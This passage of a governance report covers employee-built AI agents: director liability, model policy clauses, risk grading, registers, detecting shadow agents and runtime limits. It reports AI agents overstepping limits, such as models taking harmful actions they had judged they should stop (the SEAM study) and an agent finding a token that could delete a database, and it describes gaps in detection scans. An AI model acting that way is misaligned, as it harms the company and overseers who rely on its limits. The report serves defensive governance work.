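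Managers below the board may be more exposed. In a 2023 case about McDonald's, a Delaware court held that corporate officers also owe a duty of oversight, usually limited to their own area. Shareholders would have a stronger case against a head of finance who knew the agent could change bank details and didn't act or tell the board than against a board member who had never heard of the agent. They would still have to prove bad faith.

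Australian law sets a lower threshold. Section 180 of the Corporations Act requires directors and officers to use the care and diligence of a reasonable person in their position. The regulator can seek penalties or disqualification without proving bad faith, and the company can claim compensation. Either must show that a reasonable director would have foreseen the risk to the company and done more about it, given the burden of acting and the benefits of the activity. In *ASIC v Healey* (2011), directors breached this duty by approving accounts that classified about A$1.5 billion of short-term debt as long-term, even though management and the auditors had also missed the error.

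Directors can defend an informed business decision made in good faith, but a board that has never considered agents has no such decision to defend. Astris Law argues that directors who allow agents across a business without understanding what they can do are exposed in the same way as directors who ignore any other important risk. That seems right, but the firm's main example, an A$44.7 million penalty over the travel site Trivago's hotel rankings, was imposed on the company, not its directors. A single $600,000 loss at a large company would probably be too small to interest the regulator.

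Directors usually expect insurance to pay if someone wins a claim against them. Insurance matters particularly in Delaware, where a company can reimburse directors' legal costs in a suit brought on the company's behalf, but generally not the damages. In 2025 the insurer Berkley introduced an "absolute" AI exclusion for directors', professional and fiduciary liability policies. According to Insurance Journal, the exclusion extends to a company's AI policies and procedures and to breaches of any legal duty over the use of AI. Under that wording, a director found liable for failing to oversee the company's AI agents might have to pay the damages personally.

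## Writing the rules for employee builders

A company usually can't pass on much of the loss when an agent goes wrong, so it has good reason to set rules before its staff build one. If it already has an AI policy, that policy probably covers what staff may paste into a chatbot, not the agents they build.

### Why a chatbot policy doesn't cover agents

In *Planning Your AI Policy?*, Kelley, Skidgel and Wang (2025) of the employment law firm Littler Mendelson describe what usually goes into a general policy. They advise employers to list the AI tools that staff may use, prohibit all others, keep confidential and personal data out of public chatbots, train staff, and consider disciplining anyone who breaks the rules. Universities take a similar approach. Under Purdue University's *Artificial Intelligence Use (VII.A.5)*, for example, staff need approval before they enter sensitive or restricted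 data into an AI tool.

Suppose the finance analyst's employer has adopted all of this. The no-code platform is on the approved list, and the company has cleared it for supplier data. The analyst can then build the accounts-payable agent without breaking any data rules. But the agent can still overwrite bank details, email strangers and keep paying invoices after the analyst has left.

One common rule comes closer. Kelley and colleagues recommend that AI never make a final decision of any kind without independent human judgement. Taken literally, this forbids the agent's 6:40 a.m. run. But the analyst may not think of answering an email or updating a contact address as a decision, and the rule doesn't show which of a dozen tool calls need human judgement.

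Rules for agents therefore have to cover what an agent may change or send, whose access it uses and who looks after it, as well as what data it reads. The administrative AI policy that Georgia Tech's steering committee approved in June (Georgia Tech, 2026) treats agents differently from chatbots. Tools that a person prompts go through ordinary approval, but agents and other automations need a risk assessment before anyone develops, deploys or uses them. Requiring the assessment before development seems too early for employee builders, who often don't know what access an agent needs until they have half built it.

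### Three risk levels

A company can sort its agents with four tests:

1. Can the company undo everything the agent can do, without anyone else's help? An agent that can send email fails.
2. Does everything stay inside the company? An agent fails if it can make a payment, post online or run a web search.
3. Is the data harmless? An agent fails if it can open confidential or personal data.
4. Are people's rights and money safe from it? An agent fails if it can affect what someone is paid, owed or allowed to do.

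An agent that passes all four tests is low risk. It is high risk if it fails the fourth test or all of the first three, and medium risk otherwise. Failing the fourth test is enough by itself because a single wrong payment or rejected applicant can lead to a claim. An agent that fails the first three can send confidential data to a stranger, and the company can't get it back.

The company should grade an agent's risk by what its tools and login allow it to do, because the model may not follow its instructions. Requiring human approval shouldn't lower the grade, since someone who approves 40 payments a day may stop reading them.

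| Agent | Tests it fails | Level | Level after losing one tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers questions from the staff handbook | None | Low | Low |
| Turns press releases into social media posts and publishes them | 1, 2 | Medium | Low, if it can only draft posts |
| Looks up customers' orders and emails delivery updates | 1, 2, 3 | High | Medium, if it can only draft emails |
| Matches invoices, edits supplier records, queues payments and emails suppliers | All | High | High, whichever tool it loses |
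| Scores job applicants and emails rejections | All | High | High, even without email |

The delivery-update agent is high risk because it can open every customer's address and write to anyone. If the builder replaces the sending tool with one that only saves drafts, a colleague has to send each message, and the agent then fails only the test on data.

The accounts-payable agent is harder to move to a lower risk level because any one of three tools keeps it at high risk. One makes payments, another changes suppliers' bank details, and the third can email supplier records to a stranger. The analyst has to remove all three to bring the agent down to medium. Without them, it still reads invoices, matches them to orders and writes a list for a colleague, who queues the payments. If matching takes four minutes per invoice and queuing takes one, the agent still saves 160 of the 200 minutes that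 40 invoices take each day.

Removing email doesn't make the recruiting agent much safer, because its scores can still decide who gets an interview if the recruiter relies on them. The scoring has to be removed too.

Employees could build low-risk agents without asking permission, as long as they list them. IT would check a medium-risk agent's login and connectors before it runs unattended or colleagues use it. An employee could design a high-risk agent and test it on invented data, but professional developers would have to take it over before it used real records.

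The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies recommend classifying an agent's actions by likelihood as well as by impact and reversibility. The four tests leave out likelihood because a new agent has no record of errors from which to estimate it. Once a company has counted an agent's errors for several months, it can use those counts when deciding whether to give the agent more access.

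### Model clauses

These clauses address the builder directly. A lawyer should adapt them to local employment law.

> *Scope.* These rules cover anything you set up that lets an AI model read company data or act in a company system. They apply on any device, whether or not you wrote code.

Employees can break a rule about "AI agents" without realising they have built one. For example, an HR employee may not think of a saved prompt for ranking applicants as an agent.

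> *Permitted tools.* Use only the platforms and connectors on the approved list. Give the agent only the tools its task needs, and switch off the rest.

The first sentence forbids employees from connecting unvetted products to work accounts, which is how the Vercel breach began. The second covers connectors that come with unwanted tools, such as a mail reader that can also send mail. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency has a similar standard for government, which also calls for high-impact tools to be approved.

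> *Logins.* If other people use your agent, or it runs when nobody is there, it must not use your login. Ask IT for an account with only the access it needs. Never paste a password or key into an agent's instructions or files.

This clause would have kept the intern from reading a salary through the analyst's login, and the PocketOS agent from finding a token that could delete a database. It is also the clause builders are most likely to ignore, because they have to wait for IT to create an account. The University of Vermont's *Agentic AI Guidance* instead tells users to treat an agent's actions as their own. That may make people more careful, but it wouldn't have prevented the intern from seeing the salary.

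> *Sharing.* You may share an agent with up to ten colleagues, provided it can't show them anything they couldn't open themselves.

The condition matters more than the limit of ten, because sharing an agent with even one wrong colleague can leak a salary. The limit follows Microsoft's *Empowering employees and protecting your organization through agent governance*. A limit also keeps a whole department from depending on an agent that nobody has reviewed.

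> *Prohibited actions.* Your agent may not change its own permissions, change bank details, release a payment, accept contract terms, reject a job applicant, or delete records the company can't restore. Your manager can't waive this rule.

Each of these actions caused or could have caused serious harm in the earlier examples, such as the diverted $600,000 and the commitment to buy 200 pumps. Digital NSW's *AI agent usage and deployment guidance* (2025), written for government agencies in New South Wales, advises owners to define what an agent can do alone, what needs approval and what only people may do. This clause lists actions that only people may take. It binds only the builder, so the company still has to use technical controls to stop agents from taking them.

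> *Owner.* Every agent has a named owner and a deputy. The owner checks its work, keeps its access up to date and can switch it off. Nobody may own more than five agents without IT's agreement.

An owner is responsible for noticing when an agent goes wrong, and a deputy can take over if the owner leaves. Microsoft (2026) generally requires two owners for each agent, except the simplest ones. The limit of five agents per owner comes from Digital NSW, which sets a default of three to five so that owners can keep up with them.

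> *Review.* Grade your agent again whenever you add a tool, a data source or a permission. Ask for a review before it moves up a level, runs unattended or reaches more than ten people.

Without this clause, a builder could turn an invoice agent into a recruiting agent in an afternoon, or add a second connector through which confidential data could leak. In Europe, reviewers may also have to consult employee representatives. Microsoft's own agent for HR and IT questions needed an additional review by European works councils because it could access sensitive personal information. The company should promise an answer within a few days for medium-risk agents, because builders who have to wait two months may go ahead without approval.

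> *Outside platforms.* Before your agent logs in to another organisation's website, check that the terms allow automated access or get written permission. If the organisation objects, stop the agent that day and tell the legal team. Don't accept a vendor's terms for the company unless you have the authority.

This rule is for the analyst who never read the supplier portal's ban on automated tools. Its second sentence covers an objection sent to the shared mailbox, where the agent might read it and keep going. Kelley and colleagues remind employers to check the limits that AI vendors place on their own products, but an agent also has to comply with the terms of the sites it visits.

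> *Reporting.* If your agent does something harmful or unexpected, or nearly does, stop it and call [name and number] the same day. We won't discipline you for an honest mistake that you report promptly. This promise doesn't cover theft, deliberate harm or hiding a loss.

Reporting a diverted payment quickly gives the bank a better chance of freezing it. Georgia Tech also asks for quick reports, but it does so in a section on prohibited misuse, and its online text has a placeholder where the contact address should be. Someone whose agent has just paid the wrong supplier needs a phone number and some assurance that they won't be punished for calling.

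> *Retirement.* When you no longer need an agent, change jobs or leave the company, hand the agent to a new owner or switch it off. Cancel its logins and keys. Leave a page explaining how to do the work by hand.

This clause prevents orphaned agents and forgotten keys that still work. Microsoft deletes employees' personal agents when they leave, which is simple and safe for an agent that summarises meetings. Deleting an invoice agent that way could leave suppliers unpaid, so someone has to know how to do its job. Georgia Tech similarly requires documented knowledge of any critical process that AI supports, in case it has to suspend the tool.

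### How three published policies compare

Microsoft's internal rules, the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Use of Agentic Artificial Intelligence* and the University of Kansas' *AI Agents* all set limits on what agents can do, but differ on when a person has to step in.

| | Microsoft | Government of Canada | University of Kansas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before use | No review for the simplest read-only agents, more for those that write or act | Consult experts early, except for research and personal use that doesn't affect clients | IT reviews custom agents before deployment |
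| While running | Depends on the agent's risk | A person confirms each change, unless its impact is low and anyone can easily reverse it | People monitor agents closely and stop them if they go wrong |
| Strictest limit | The riskiest agents need a special exception | Lawyers identify uses that are inappropriate because nobody can fully undo them | No agent may control a live session in a finance, HR, clinical or research system |
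| When the owner leaves | Delete personal agents | Pause, reassign or switch off | No specific rule |

Microsoft sorts agents into four colours. Green agents get automatic approval, and yellow ones can go live while reviewers check them. Amber agents have to wait for approval, and red ones need an exception. The reviewers consider an agent's data, security and login, whether it writes as well as reads, and whether it acts outside the company's own systems. Their published criteria don't include whether anyone can undo an agent's actions. That is a serious omission for yellow agents, because they could make an irreversible payment before the review finishes.

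The Canadian guide gives much more weight to reversibility. Its two main principles for agents are "recoverability" and "bounded autonomy", which means tight limits on an agent's data, tools and permissions. It also recommends read-only access by default. But confirming every change takes time. The accounts-payable agent can make three changes per invoice (the supplier's record, the payment and the email), so 40 invoices a day could require 120 confirmations. At 30 seconds each, that is an hour's work, and attention would probably slip well before the end. The guide describes this problem and recommends that departments plan for it.

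The Kansas advisory is the easiest for a non-programmer to follow. It recommends one tool, Copilot Studio, and calls for a documented review before anyone automates official finance work. The ban on controlling live finance sessions would stop the analyst from running an agent in a browser logged in to the accounts. It's less clear whether the ban covers an agent that reaches the same accounts through a connector.

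The University of Missouri System's *Responsible Use of AI Tools* is stricter. It treats agents as high risk until the institution explicitly approves them, and asks for human review before an AI tool carries out any action it suggests. That rules out unattended agents, even one that files the builder's own meeting notes.

Most companies would probably do best to combine Microsoft's graded review with the Canadian test of whether someone can easily undo the action. This is a judgement about how the rules would work, because none of the three documents measures whether its rules reduce harm. Microsoft says it prevents most violations before they occur, but gives no figures.

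### Ban, open permission or graded permission

A company could avoid most of this work by banning employee-built agents. That may be reasonable for a small firm with nobody able to review them.

The six cybersecurity agencies come fairly close to recommending a ban on agents for work like the analyst's. They advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which rules out handling payments. But they also recommend expanding agents' access in phases and requiring approval for high-impact actions, which an agent limited to low-risk tasks would not take. The limit therefore makes more sense as a starting point, and the agencies want organisations to put safety ahead of efficiency until security practices and standards mature. A company should still apply the limit literally to employees who build agents without professional help.

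The agencies also suggest looking for alternatives to agents, such as eliminating low-value work. Digital NSW says ordinary automation suits jobs like routing invoices by fixed rules. Ordinary software could also do much of the analyst's matching by comparing order numbers and amounts, with a person handling the exceptions.

#### Whether bans work

The main quantitative argument against bans comes from *Governing Bring Your Own AI* (Bello and Hastings, 2026), which models employees' use of personal AI accounts at work. The paper compares five levels of control, starting with a bare ban. One measure, the gap score, is roughly the share of protections in existing AI frameworks that a company can't enforce. It stays at its starting level of 0.77 under a ban, but falls to 0.08 with all seven of the paper's technical controls, such as software that blocks confidential uploads.

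This result depends on Bello and Hastings's assumption that a company with a ban uses none of the seven controls. The gap is 0.77 × (1 − 0.9*c*), where *c* is the share of controls in use, so under a ban *c* is zero and the gap can't fall. If the company enforced its ban with three of the controls, the gap would be 0.47, the same as for a company that allowed approved tools and used three controls. The model therefore supports only the conclusion that a ban without enforcement changes little. It doesn't show that permission is safer than an enforced ban. Bello and Hastings also chose the parameters themselves, and they modelled personal accounts, not agents.

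Their case studies are more useful for understanding why people get around bans. Samsung allowed staff to use ChatGPT in 2023, and within about twenty days three engineers had given it source code and other confidential material. Samsung then banned it. Bello and Hastings argue that the ban removed the tool but not the engineers' reason for wanting it. At an American community bank in 2026, an employee used a personal device and account to upload customers' Social Security numbers to an unapproved AI application. The bank then blocked unapproved AI sites and tightened access to data. The tighter access was probably more useful, because blocking sites on the bank's network wouldn't necessarily stop someone using a personal device.

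Whether a ban reduces harm depends on how many people ignore it and how much more harmful their hidden agents are than permitted ones. Suppose a share *s* of would-be builders go ahead in secret, and each hidden agent causes *k* times the expected loss of an agent built under graded rules. The ban then reduces losses only if *s* × *k* is less than 1. Canale and Soulis cite a survey in which 44% of employees admitted breaking AI policies. If the same share of builders ignored a ban, it would reduce losses only if hidden agents were less than about 2.3 times (1 ÷ 0.44) as harmful as those built under graded rules.

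Nobody seems to have measured *k*. It could easily exceed 2.3, because a hidden agent has no reviewer or deputy and probably uses the builder's own login. But people might be less willing to build a forbidden agent than to paste text into a forbidden chatbot, which would make *s* smaller. The formula also leaves out the value of the permitted agents' work.

#### Encouragement without limits

The Clutch survey found that many employers want their staff to build agents. A product manager at Microsoft said the company wanted all its employees to build them. GitLab's *Guiding Principles* include "Empower builders, not just users".

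Letting employees build agents freely suits low-risk agents but works badly once agents can take actions, because the employee who builds one may be the only person who knows what it can do. GitLab's *AI Engineering* strongly encourages staff to experiment, but requires experimental AI projects to carry a notice saying they are unofficial and not recommended for production use. The notice warns colleagues but doesn't limit what the agent can do with its login.

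Urging everyone to build agents can also weaken the company's legal position, because the company would then find it very hard to argue that the analyst was acting outside the job.

Some employers both encourage and control the use of AI agents. Singapore is preparing to give agents to around 150,000 public officers. GovInsider's *Singapore gears up to scale public sector's use of AI agents* reports that the country's technology agency is building a registry of who owns each agent and what it does.

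#### The cost of grading

Graded permission lets employees build simple agents freely and lets reviewers spend their time on the riskier ones. Suppose a company has 300 agents, of which 30 are high risk and 90 are medium risk. If a high-risk review takes 16 hours, a medium-risk review takes one hour, and the rest need no review, the total is 570 hours, or about a third of one person's working year. Giving all 300 agents the 16-hour review would take 4,800 hours, or nearly three people's work for a year.

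Even graded reviews can become impractical when a company has too many agents. Microsoft has more than 500,000 apps and agents enabled. Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft Puts Agent 365 to Work* (2026) reports that this is too many to review manually, so Microsoft uses automated rules to pick out agents by their permissions, connectors and use. Microsoft sells the software that does this, but a large company would probably still need something similar.

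The other weakness is that builders grade the risk of their own agents, at least at first. The analyst might call the accounts-payable agent medium risk because its instructions tell it to pay only matched invoices. IT can catch a grade that is too low by comparing it with the permissions on the agent's account. For most companies, graded permission with a short list of banned actions still seems better than a general ban or open permission.

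### Rules the company doesn't enforce

A company can be worse off with a strict rule it ignores than with a modest one it follows. Suppose the policy requires IT to review every agent that can make payments, but IT has reviewed only 4 of the 60 it knows about. One of the 56 unreviewed agents then emails a supplier's bank details to a fraudster, and the supplier sues for negligence.

In an American lawsuit, the supplier's lawyers can usually demand both the policy and the review records. The policy is evidence that the company knew about the risk and thought a review was a sensible precaution, and the records show that it didn't do one. American courts generally let a jury consider a company's breach of its own rules as evidence of negligence, but don't usually treat the breach as proof. If they did, companies would have a reason to write weak rules or none.

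An approval gate can cause the same problem. If the policy requires a person to check every payment but, according to the log, staff approved 950 of the last 1,000 within two seconds each, the company will struggle to call this human oversight. If it also told customers that a person checks every refund, a regulator could call that statement deceptive.

Employees can also use a rule the company hasn't enforced. An analyst dismissed for failing to register an agent could point to 30 colleagues who did the same and kept their jobs. In an American discrimination case, this uneven treatment can help show that the stated reason for the dismissal wasn't the real one. In the UK, it can help an employee argue that the dismissal was unfair.

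Broad rules are the hardest to enforce. Kelley and colleagues recommend prohibiting every AI system that the policy doesn't explicitly approve. They also point out that software makers now build AI into ordinary products, so staff may use it without realising. A routine software update could therefore put much of the company in breach of such a rule.

Kelley and colleagues also suggest periodic audits. Before adopting a clause, the company should decide who will check compliance, how often and from what records. It should narrow any clause that nobody can check. For example, it could replace "IT reviews every agent" with "IT reviews every agent before its first payment", and set the payment system to reject any agent account that IT hasn't cleared.

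## Finding and registering agents

IT can't grade an agent's risk, clear it for payments, name a deputy or cancel its keys unless it knows the agent exists. A shadow agent is one that runs on company devices or data without the company's knowledge or approval, so it complies with the rules only if its builder happens to follow them.

Most companies seem to have incomplete information about the AI they use. Kurtz and Krawiecka write that most organisations can't say what their AI systems can access or who is responsible when they cause harm. Canale and Soulis cite a vendor's study of its own customers, in which security teams could see roughly a third of the AI in use. The vendor sells discovery software, so the fraction may be too low.

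Canale and Soulis also model how unapproved tools accumulate. Each month the company removes a share *d* of them, staff create new ones, and existing agents add more on their own at a rate *r* per existing tool. The total levels off if *r* is smaller than *d* and grows exponentially if *r* is larger. In their example, *r* is 10% and each employee with an agent creates half a tool a month. If the company removes 5% a month, the total grows without limit. At 15%, it levels off at 10 tools per employee with an agent (0.5 ÷ (0.15 − 0.10)).

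Nobody has measured *r*, and Canale and Soulis don't suggest that any real company is past the threshold. The model is still useful for one point about *d*, which is that a company can't deliberately remove a tool it hasn't found, although some tools disappear because people abandon them.

### What to put in the register

An agent register is the company's list of its agents, with the owner, purpose, access and risk level of each. There is no agreed set of fields. In a 2026 draft, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues), the US standards agency NIST asked the public which details an agent's identity needs. The draft drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026).

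A company can choose its fields by imagining that an agent is misbehaving and its builder is on holiday. Whoever picks up the phone needs to know what the agent can touch, whom to call and how to stop it. This is the entry for the accounts-payable agent as the analyst first built it:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Name | Accounts-payable agent, no. 147 |
| Purpose | Match invoices to purchase orders and queue payments |
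| Owner and deputy | The finance analyst; no deputy |
| Platform | The company's no-code platform |
| Trigger | Any email to the shared mailbox, day or night |
| Login | The analyst's own |
| Tools | Open attachments, search orders, edit supplier records, queue payments, send email |
| Data within reach | Invoices, orders, suppliers' bank details, payroll |
| Users | The accounts-payable team, and suppliers by email |
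| Risk level | High |
| Last check | None |
| How to stop it | Switch it off on the platform, then cancel its access to the mailbox and accounts |
| Work without it | Match and queue by hand, about 200 minutes a day |

A reviewer can quickly see that the agent needs a deputy and a different login, and that it shouldn't be able to edit bank details. The analyst would probably have left payroll off the list, because the agent has no reason to open it. IT should therefore fill in the data and tools from the login's actual permissions, and the owner should fill in the purpose.

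For agents on laptops, the register should also record whether the agent asks for approval before it acts. The device inventory in Microsoft's Defender security software has a field for this, according to Microsoft's documentation. The register should list where the company keeps an agent's keys, but not the keys themselves. A low-risk agent needs only a name, an owner, a purpose and a list of tools, because a long form would discourage people from registering it.

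### The life of an entry

The best time to register an agent is when its builder asks for a login for it, because the agent can't do much without one. In Entra Agent ID, Microsoft's service for managing agents' accounts, every agent identity must have a sponsor. Microsoft defines the sponsor as the person or group who answers for the agent's purpose and decides whether the company still needs it. An optional technical owner manages the agent's settings and credentials.

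If an agent's builder names no sponsor, the builder usually becomes the sponsor. For the accounts-payable agent, the head of accounts payable would be a better sponsor than the analyst who built it, because the analyst may be reluctant to retire it.

When the analyst adds a tool, the agent's register entry is out of date until somebody updates it, and the analyst may forget. Automatically comparing the permissions in the register with those on the agent's account each week would catch most such changes. It would miss a new tool that uses a permission the account already had, so the tools in the register also need to be compared with the platform's own list.

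A change of owner is easier to automate because HR already records it. Microsoft offers workflows that email a departing sponsor's manager and fellow sponsors, and transfer the agent to the manager. Microsoft's *Configure Lifecycle Workflows for Sponsor Mover/Leaver Scenarios* warns that without these workflows the transfer happens silently. A manager who has never heard of an agent that pays suppliers could then be responsible for it.

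Regular checks catch agents that nobody uses. Microsoft's IT department periodically requires employees to confirm that they are still responsible for their agents. Owners may confirm without checking if it takes only one click, so they should also review a sample of each agent's recent actions. At ten minutes per agent each quarter, the company in the earlier example would spend 80 hours a year checking its 120 medium- and high-risk agents.

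The company should disable an agent before deleting it, because some agents are needed only at the end of the year. In Entra, a sponsor with no technical skills can disable or delete an agent, and the technical owner can reverse the deletion. The company should keep the agent's closed entry in the register, since a supplier may dispute a payment months later.

### Why each agent needs its own identity

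Company systems identify an agent by its login, whether or not it is in the register. If the agent uses an analyst's login, the accounting system can't distinguish payments the agent queued from those the analyst queued. IT also can't cut off the agent's access without locking the analyst out of the accounts, which it might hesitate to do on the last day of the month.

Suppose IT instead creates an account called `ap-agent`. IT can then disable that account in a minute while the analyst keeps working. The accounting system records that `ap-agent` changed a supplier's address, and the register connects `ap-agent` to the analyst. Booth and colleagues want to build both links into a NIST demonstration project, so that a company can trace an action to an agent and the agent to a person. If a colleague asked for the change, the record should name the colleague too.

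A separate account doesn't by itself reduce the agent's access. If IT copies the analyst's permissions to `ap-agent`, the agent can still open payroll. Kurtz and Krawiecka recommend just-in-time access, in which a system grants a permission for one task and withdraws it when the task ends. The agent could then queue payments only during a run, and someone who stole its key between runs could do very little with it.

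In their joint guidance, the six cybersecurity agencies go further and call for a trusted registry that the company regularly compares with the agents that are running, and for systems to refuse any agent or key that isn't on it. This blocks an unregistered agent that has its own key, but not a shadow agent using the analyst's login, because the system identifies it as the analyst. The company has to look for shadow agents like this some other way.

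### Ways to find shadow agents

The easiest way to start is to ask employees which agents they have built. Most employees in the Clutch survey said their employer encouraged them to build agents, so many builders have no reason to hide them. If a company gave everyone a month to register agents without blame, it would probably find a good number.

An administrator can next check **platform inventories**. The company's no-code platform already lists its agents, so an administrator could find the accounts-payable agent in an afternoon. Administrators can usually also list the outside apps that staff have connected to work accounts, which would reveal a personal AI assistant reading a work mailbox. Microsoft tells companies to register every agent, including those built on other platforms, but its inventory can't show agents that never use a platform it covers.

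**Network traffic** shows which AI services company devices contact. Security products recognise these services by comparing connections with a catalogue. Microsoft's catalogue lists more than 31,000 applications, and its product can't discover any that aren't listed. Canale and Soulis explain that traffic also doesn't show which program opened a connection, so an approved assistant and an unapproved script look the same if they use the same model provider. A laptop at home may bypass the company network, and a model that runs on the laptop sends nothing out.

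**Device scans** examine the laptop itself. An ordinary software inventory lists installed programs, but a Python script of a few dozen lines has no installer, so the inventory shows only Python itself. Microsoft's Defender can now list supported AI agents and Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers on Windows devices, and the user of each. The feature is in preview, requires a particular licence and raises no alerts. Miller (2026), in *Find and Secure Local AI Tools with Defender for Endpoint*, calls the range of agents Defender can help protect narrow but important.

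**Configuration files** can reveal an agent that isn't running. Claude Desktop, Cursor and similar products keep a list of their MCP servers in the user's folders, so a scan can show that somebody has connected one to the accounts. In a vendor's study of nearly 10,000 developers' machines, about half had at least one MCP server. But a scan may miss lists kept in individual project folders, and tools that a script defines in its own code. Old files can also mislead. Canale and Soulis's detector once reported a GitHub product that wasn't installed, because another product had started using the same folder.

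**Spending records**, such as expense claims and bills from model providers, show who pays for AI, but they miss free tools. In the survey of 48,000 people that Canale and Soulis cite, 70% of employees who used AI at work used free public tools and 42% used tools from their employer. An agent on a platform the company already pays for may not produce a separate charge either.

The analyst could have built the same invoice agent in several ways, and each method would find only some of them:

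| Method | On the company's platform | In a desktop AI app | As a script on a laptop | In a personal AI account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platform inventory | Yes | No | No | Yes, if it lists connected apps |
| Network traffic | No | Often | Often, but not which program | Only visits to the website |
| Device scan | No | Yes, if the product is listed | Sometimes, while it runs | No |
| Configuration files | No | Usually | Rarely | No |
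| Spending records | Rarely | If the company pays | If the company pays | If the employee claims it back |

The script is the hardest to find, and it may have all the access of the person who wrote it.

### A test of detection on one laptop

Canale and Soulis built a free Windows program, Agent Detector, to find agents of this kind. In November 2026, they tested it on 12 synthetic agents, 3 AI components that weren't agents by themselves (such as an MCP server running alone) and 9 ordinary programs. Most of the agents repeatedly contacted a real model provider with an invalid key, so they sent no prompts and cost nothing. Most also ran harmless commands through a shell, a program that carries out typed instructions.

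The paper calls three of the ordinary programs behavioural twins. Each ran the same script as one of the agents, with the same commands and timing, but contacted a service unrelated to AI, such as a public library of Python code.

The researchers compared Agent Detector with three simpler methods. One looked for the names of known products. The other two used only behaviour, flagging any program that had a secure internet connection and had started a shell. The stricter of the two also required the program to be one that runs scripts, such as Python.

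| Method | Agents found, of 12 | Ordinary programs wrongly flagged, of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Product names | 0 | 0 |
| Behaviour, script-running programs only | 9 | 4 |
| Behaviour, any program | 10 | 4 |
| Agent Detector | 12 | 0 |

These results are for an ordinary user account. A program counts as flagged if the method flagged it in most of five runs. Both behaviour rules inevitably flagged all three twins, because a twin differs from its agent only in the service it contacts. They also flagged a routine installation of a code package. On the researchers' machine, the broader rule flagged a code editor and part of Windows.

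Agent Detector did better because it identifies the service at the other end of the connection before it analyses behaviour. It also found all three AI components. But it found two of the agents in only three of the five runs, and it found 11 of the 12 when the researchers repeated the test with administrator rights.

#### Agents that come and go

One of those two agents called its model every ten seconds and closed the connection in between, which is closer to the way many real agents work. The researchers ran it for about seven minutes, scanned at 40 random moments, and detected it 15 times.

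That detection rate applies while the agent is working. Suppose the analyst's script runs for three minutes each morning and the company scans once an hour, at a random minute. The scan has a 5% chance of falling within the run and, at the same detection rate, about a 1.9% chance of catching the agent. Over 20 working days, the chance of catching it at least once is about 32%. If the scan always ran on the hour and the script always ran at 6:40, the chance would be zero, so companies should vary the scan times.

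A constant connection can be hard to identify too. Many model providers share internet addresses with unrelated websites, so Agent Detector relies on Windows' temporary record of which domain names the laptop recently looked up. For the four such providers in the test, that record expired within five minutes while the agents stayed connected, so an hourly scan would usually miss these agents. Anthropic has its own address range, so connections to it remain identifiable.

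Agent Detector missed an agent that ran for five seconds between scans, one that reached its model through an unknown intermediary, and one that ran inside Windows Subsystem for Linux.

#### How far to trust the result

Canale and Soulis acknowledge their test's limits and say it is too small to rank detectors. They used one laptop and synthetic agents, and scanned within seconds of starting each agent, when detection is easiest. They also corrected the detector after it failed on five of these 21 agents and ordinary programs, so its later success on those five isn't an independent test.

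The absence of false alarms is particularly weak evidence. A detector that wrongly flagged one ordinary program in five would still have a 13% chance of flagging none out of nine (0.8⁹). An office has far more than nine programs. The failure of the behaviour rules is more convincing because it follows from how they work. Before relying on any detector, a company should test it on a few dozen of its own laptops and count the mistakes.

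### The law on monitoring staff devices

A scan that reports which agents an employee runs is employee monitoring, and under the GDPR the employer needs a legal basis for it. Consent rarely works, because an employee can't freely refuse an employer, so companies normally rely on their legitimate interest in keeping their systems secure. Public authorities can't rely on legitimate interest when performing their tasks.

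The employer must also tell staff about the scan and collect no more than it needs. Agent Detector records a tool's name but not prompts, file contents or passwords. Even so, Canale and Soulis point out that hourly reports of an active agent gradually show when somebody works. The company therefore has to decide how long to keep the reports and who can search them. Canale and Soulis advise employers to assume that scanning every laptop every hour requires a data protection impact assessment, a written analysis of whether the monitoring is necessary and proportionate.

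In France, an employer with at least 50 employees must inform and consult its works council, the elected body that represents staff, before it introduces a means of monitoring them, such as a scan for agents. It must also tell employees beforehand about any device that collects information about them personally. The French data protection authority generally considers permanent surveillance excessive and expects employers to check that no less intrusive method would work. German works councils have more power, because an employer generally needs their agreement to introduce technology that can monitor staff.

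Because of these rules, a company should check the list of agents on its own platform before scanning employees' laptops, since the list reveals much less about individuals. In France, it also can't run a pilot scan in secret. Microsoft's device scans run silently and don't notify users, according to its deployment guidance as quoted by Canale and Soulis, but an employer that uses them still has to inform its staff.

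The United States has no general equivalent. Federal law restricts the interception of communications, with broad exceptions for employers. A few states, including New York, require employers to give written notice before monitoring employees' email or internet use.

### Informing users or blocking their agents

When Agent Detector finds an unapproved agent, it notifies the user but doesn't stop the agent. It opens a window that lists the agent, links to the company's AI policy and stays open until the user ticks a box. The window returns after every scan that still finds the agent, so ticking the box doesn't count as permission.

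Canale and Soulis argue that most people who run shadow agents mean well and may not know a policy exists. If the company blocks their agents, some will run them on personal devices, where the company can't see them. Companies already have software that can block programs, and a detector can give that software evidence.

The security objection is that knowing about a dangerous agent doesn't make it less dangerous. LaPorte (2026) writes in *How to move from AI discovery to AI enforcement*, "Discovery found the AI. Enforcement has to stop it." If the analyst's agent can overwrite bank details, a notice at nine o'clock comes too late for the invoice that arrived at 6:40. The ticked box is also weak evidence that anybody read the notice, because Canale and Soulis acknowledge that any program running under the user's login could write the same record, and a shadow agent is such a program.

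Blocking also has practical limits. Microsoft lets administrators block common ways of running the assistant OpenClaw (Microsoft, 2026), but Canale and Soulis found that Microsoft could block only OpenClaw among the agents on its list. A company can't block a script by product name if the script has none. It can stop Python from running, but that would also stop every legitimate Python script on the laptop.

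The response to an unregistered agent should depend on what the agent can do. If it only summarises the builder's own notes, a notice with a link to the registration form and two weeks to fill it in is enough. If it can move money, delete records or send confidential data outside the company, IT should suspend its access the same day, even if that means temporarily changing the builder's own permissions. Someone should phone the builder before the suspension, because the agent may be due to process 40 invoices the next morning.

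## Limits enforced while an agent runs

An agent that IT has found and registered can still pay the wrong supplier. Better instructions make that less likely, but only a limit outside the model can rule it out. Even a model that recognises a harmful action may carry it out. *SEAM* (2026) asked models whether to stop or proceed with harmful computer tasks, then compared their answers with what they did when running the same tasks. When a model had answered "stop", it still took the harmful action in 16% to 68% of runs, depending on the model and its settings.

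### Allowed tools

An allow list names the tools an agent may call, and the program that runs the tools blocks all others. If the payment tool isn't on the list, no wording in an invoice can make the agent call it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies recommend listing approved versions too, which protects the company if an update changes what a tool does.

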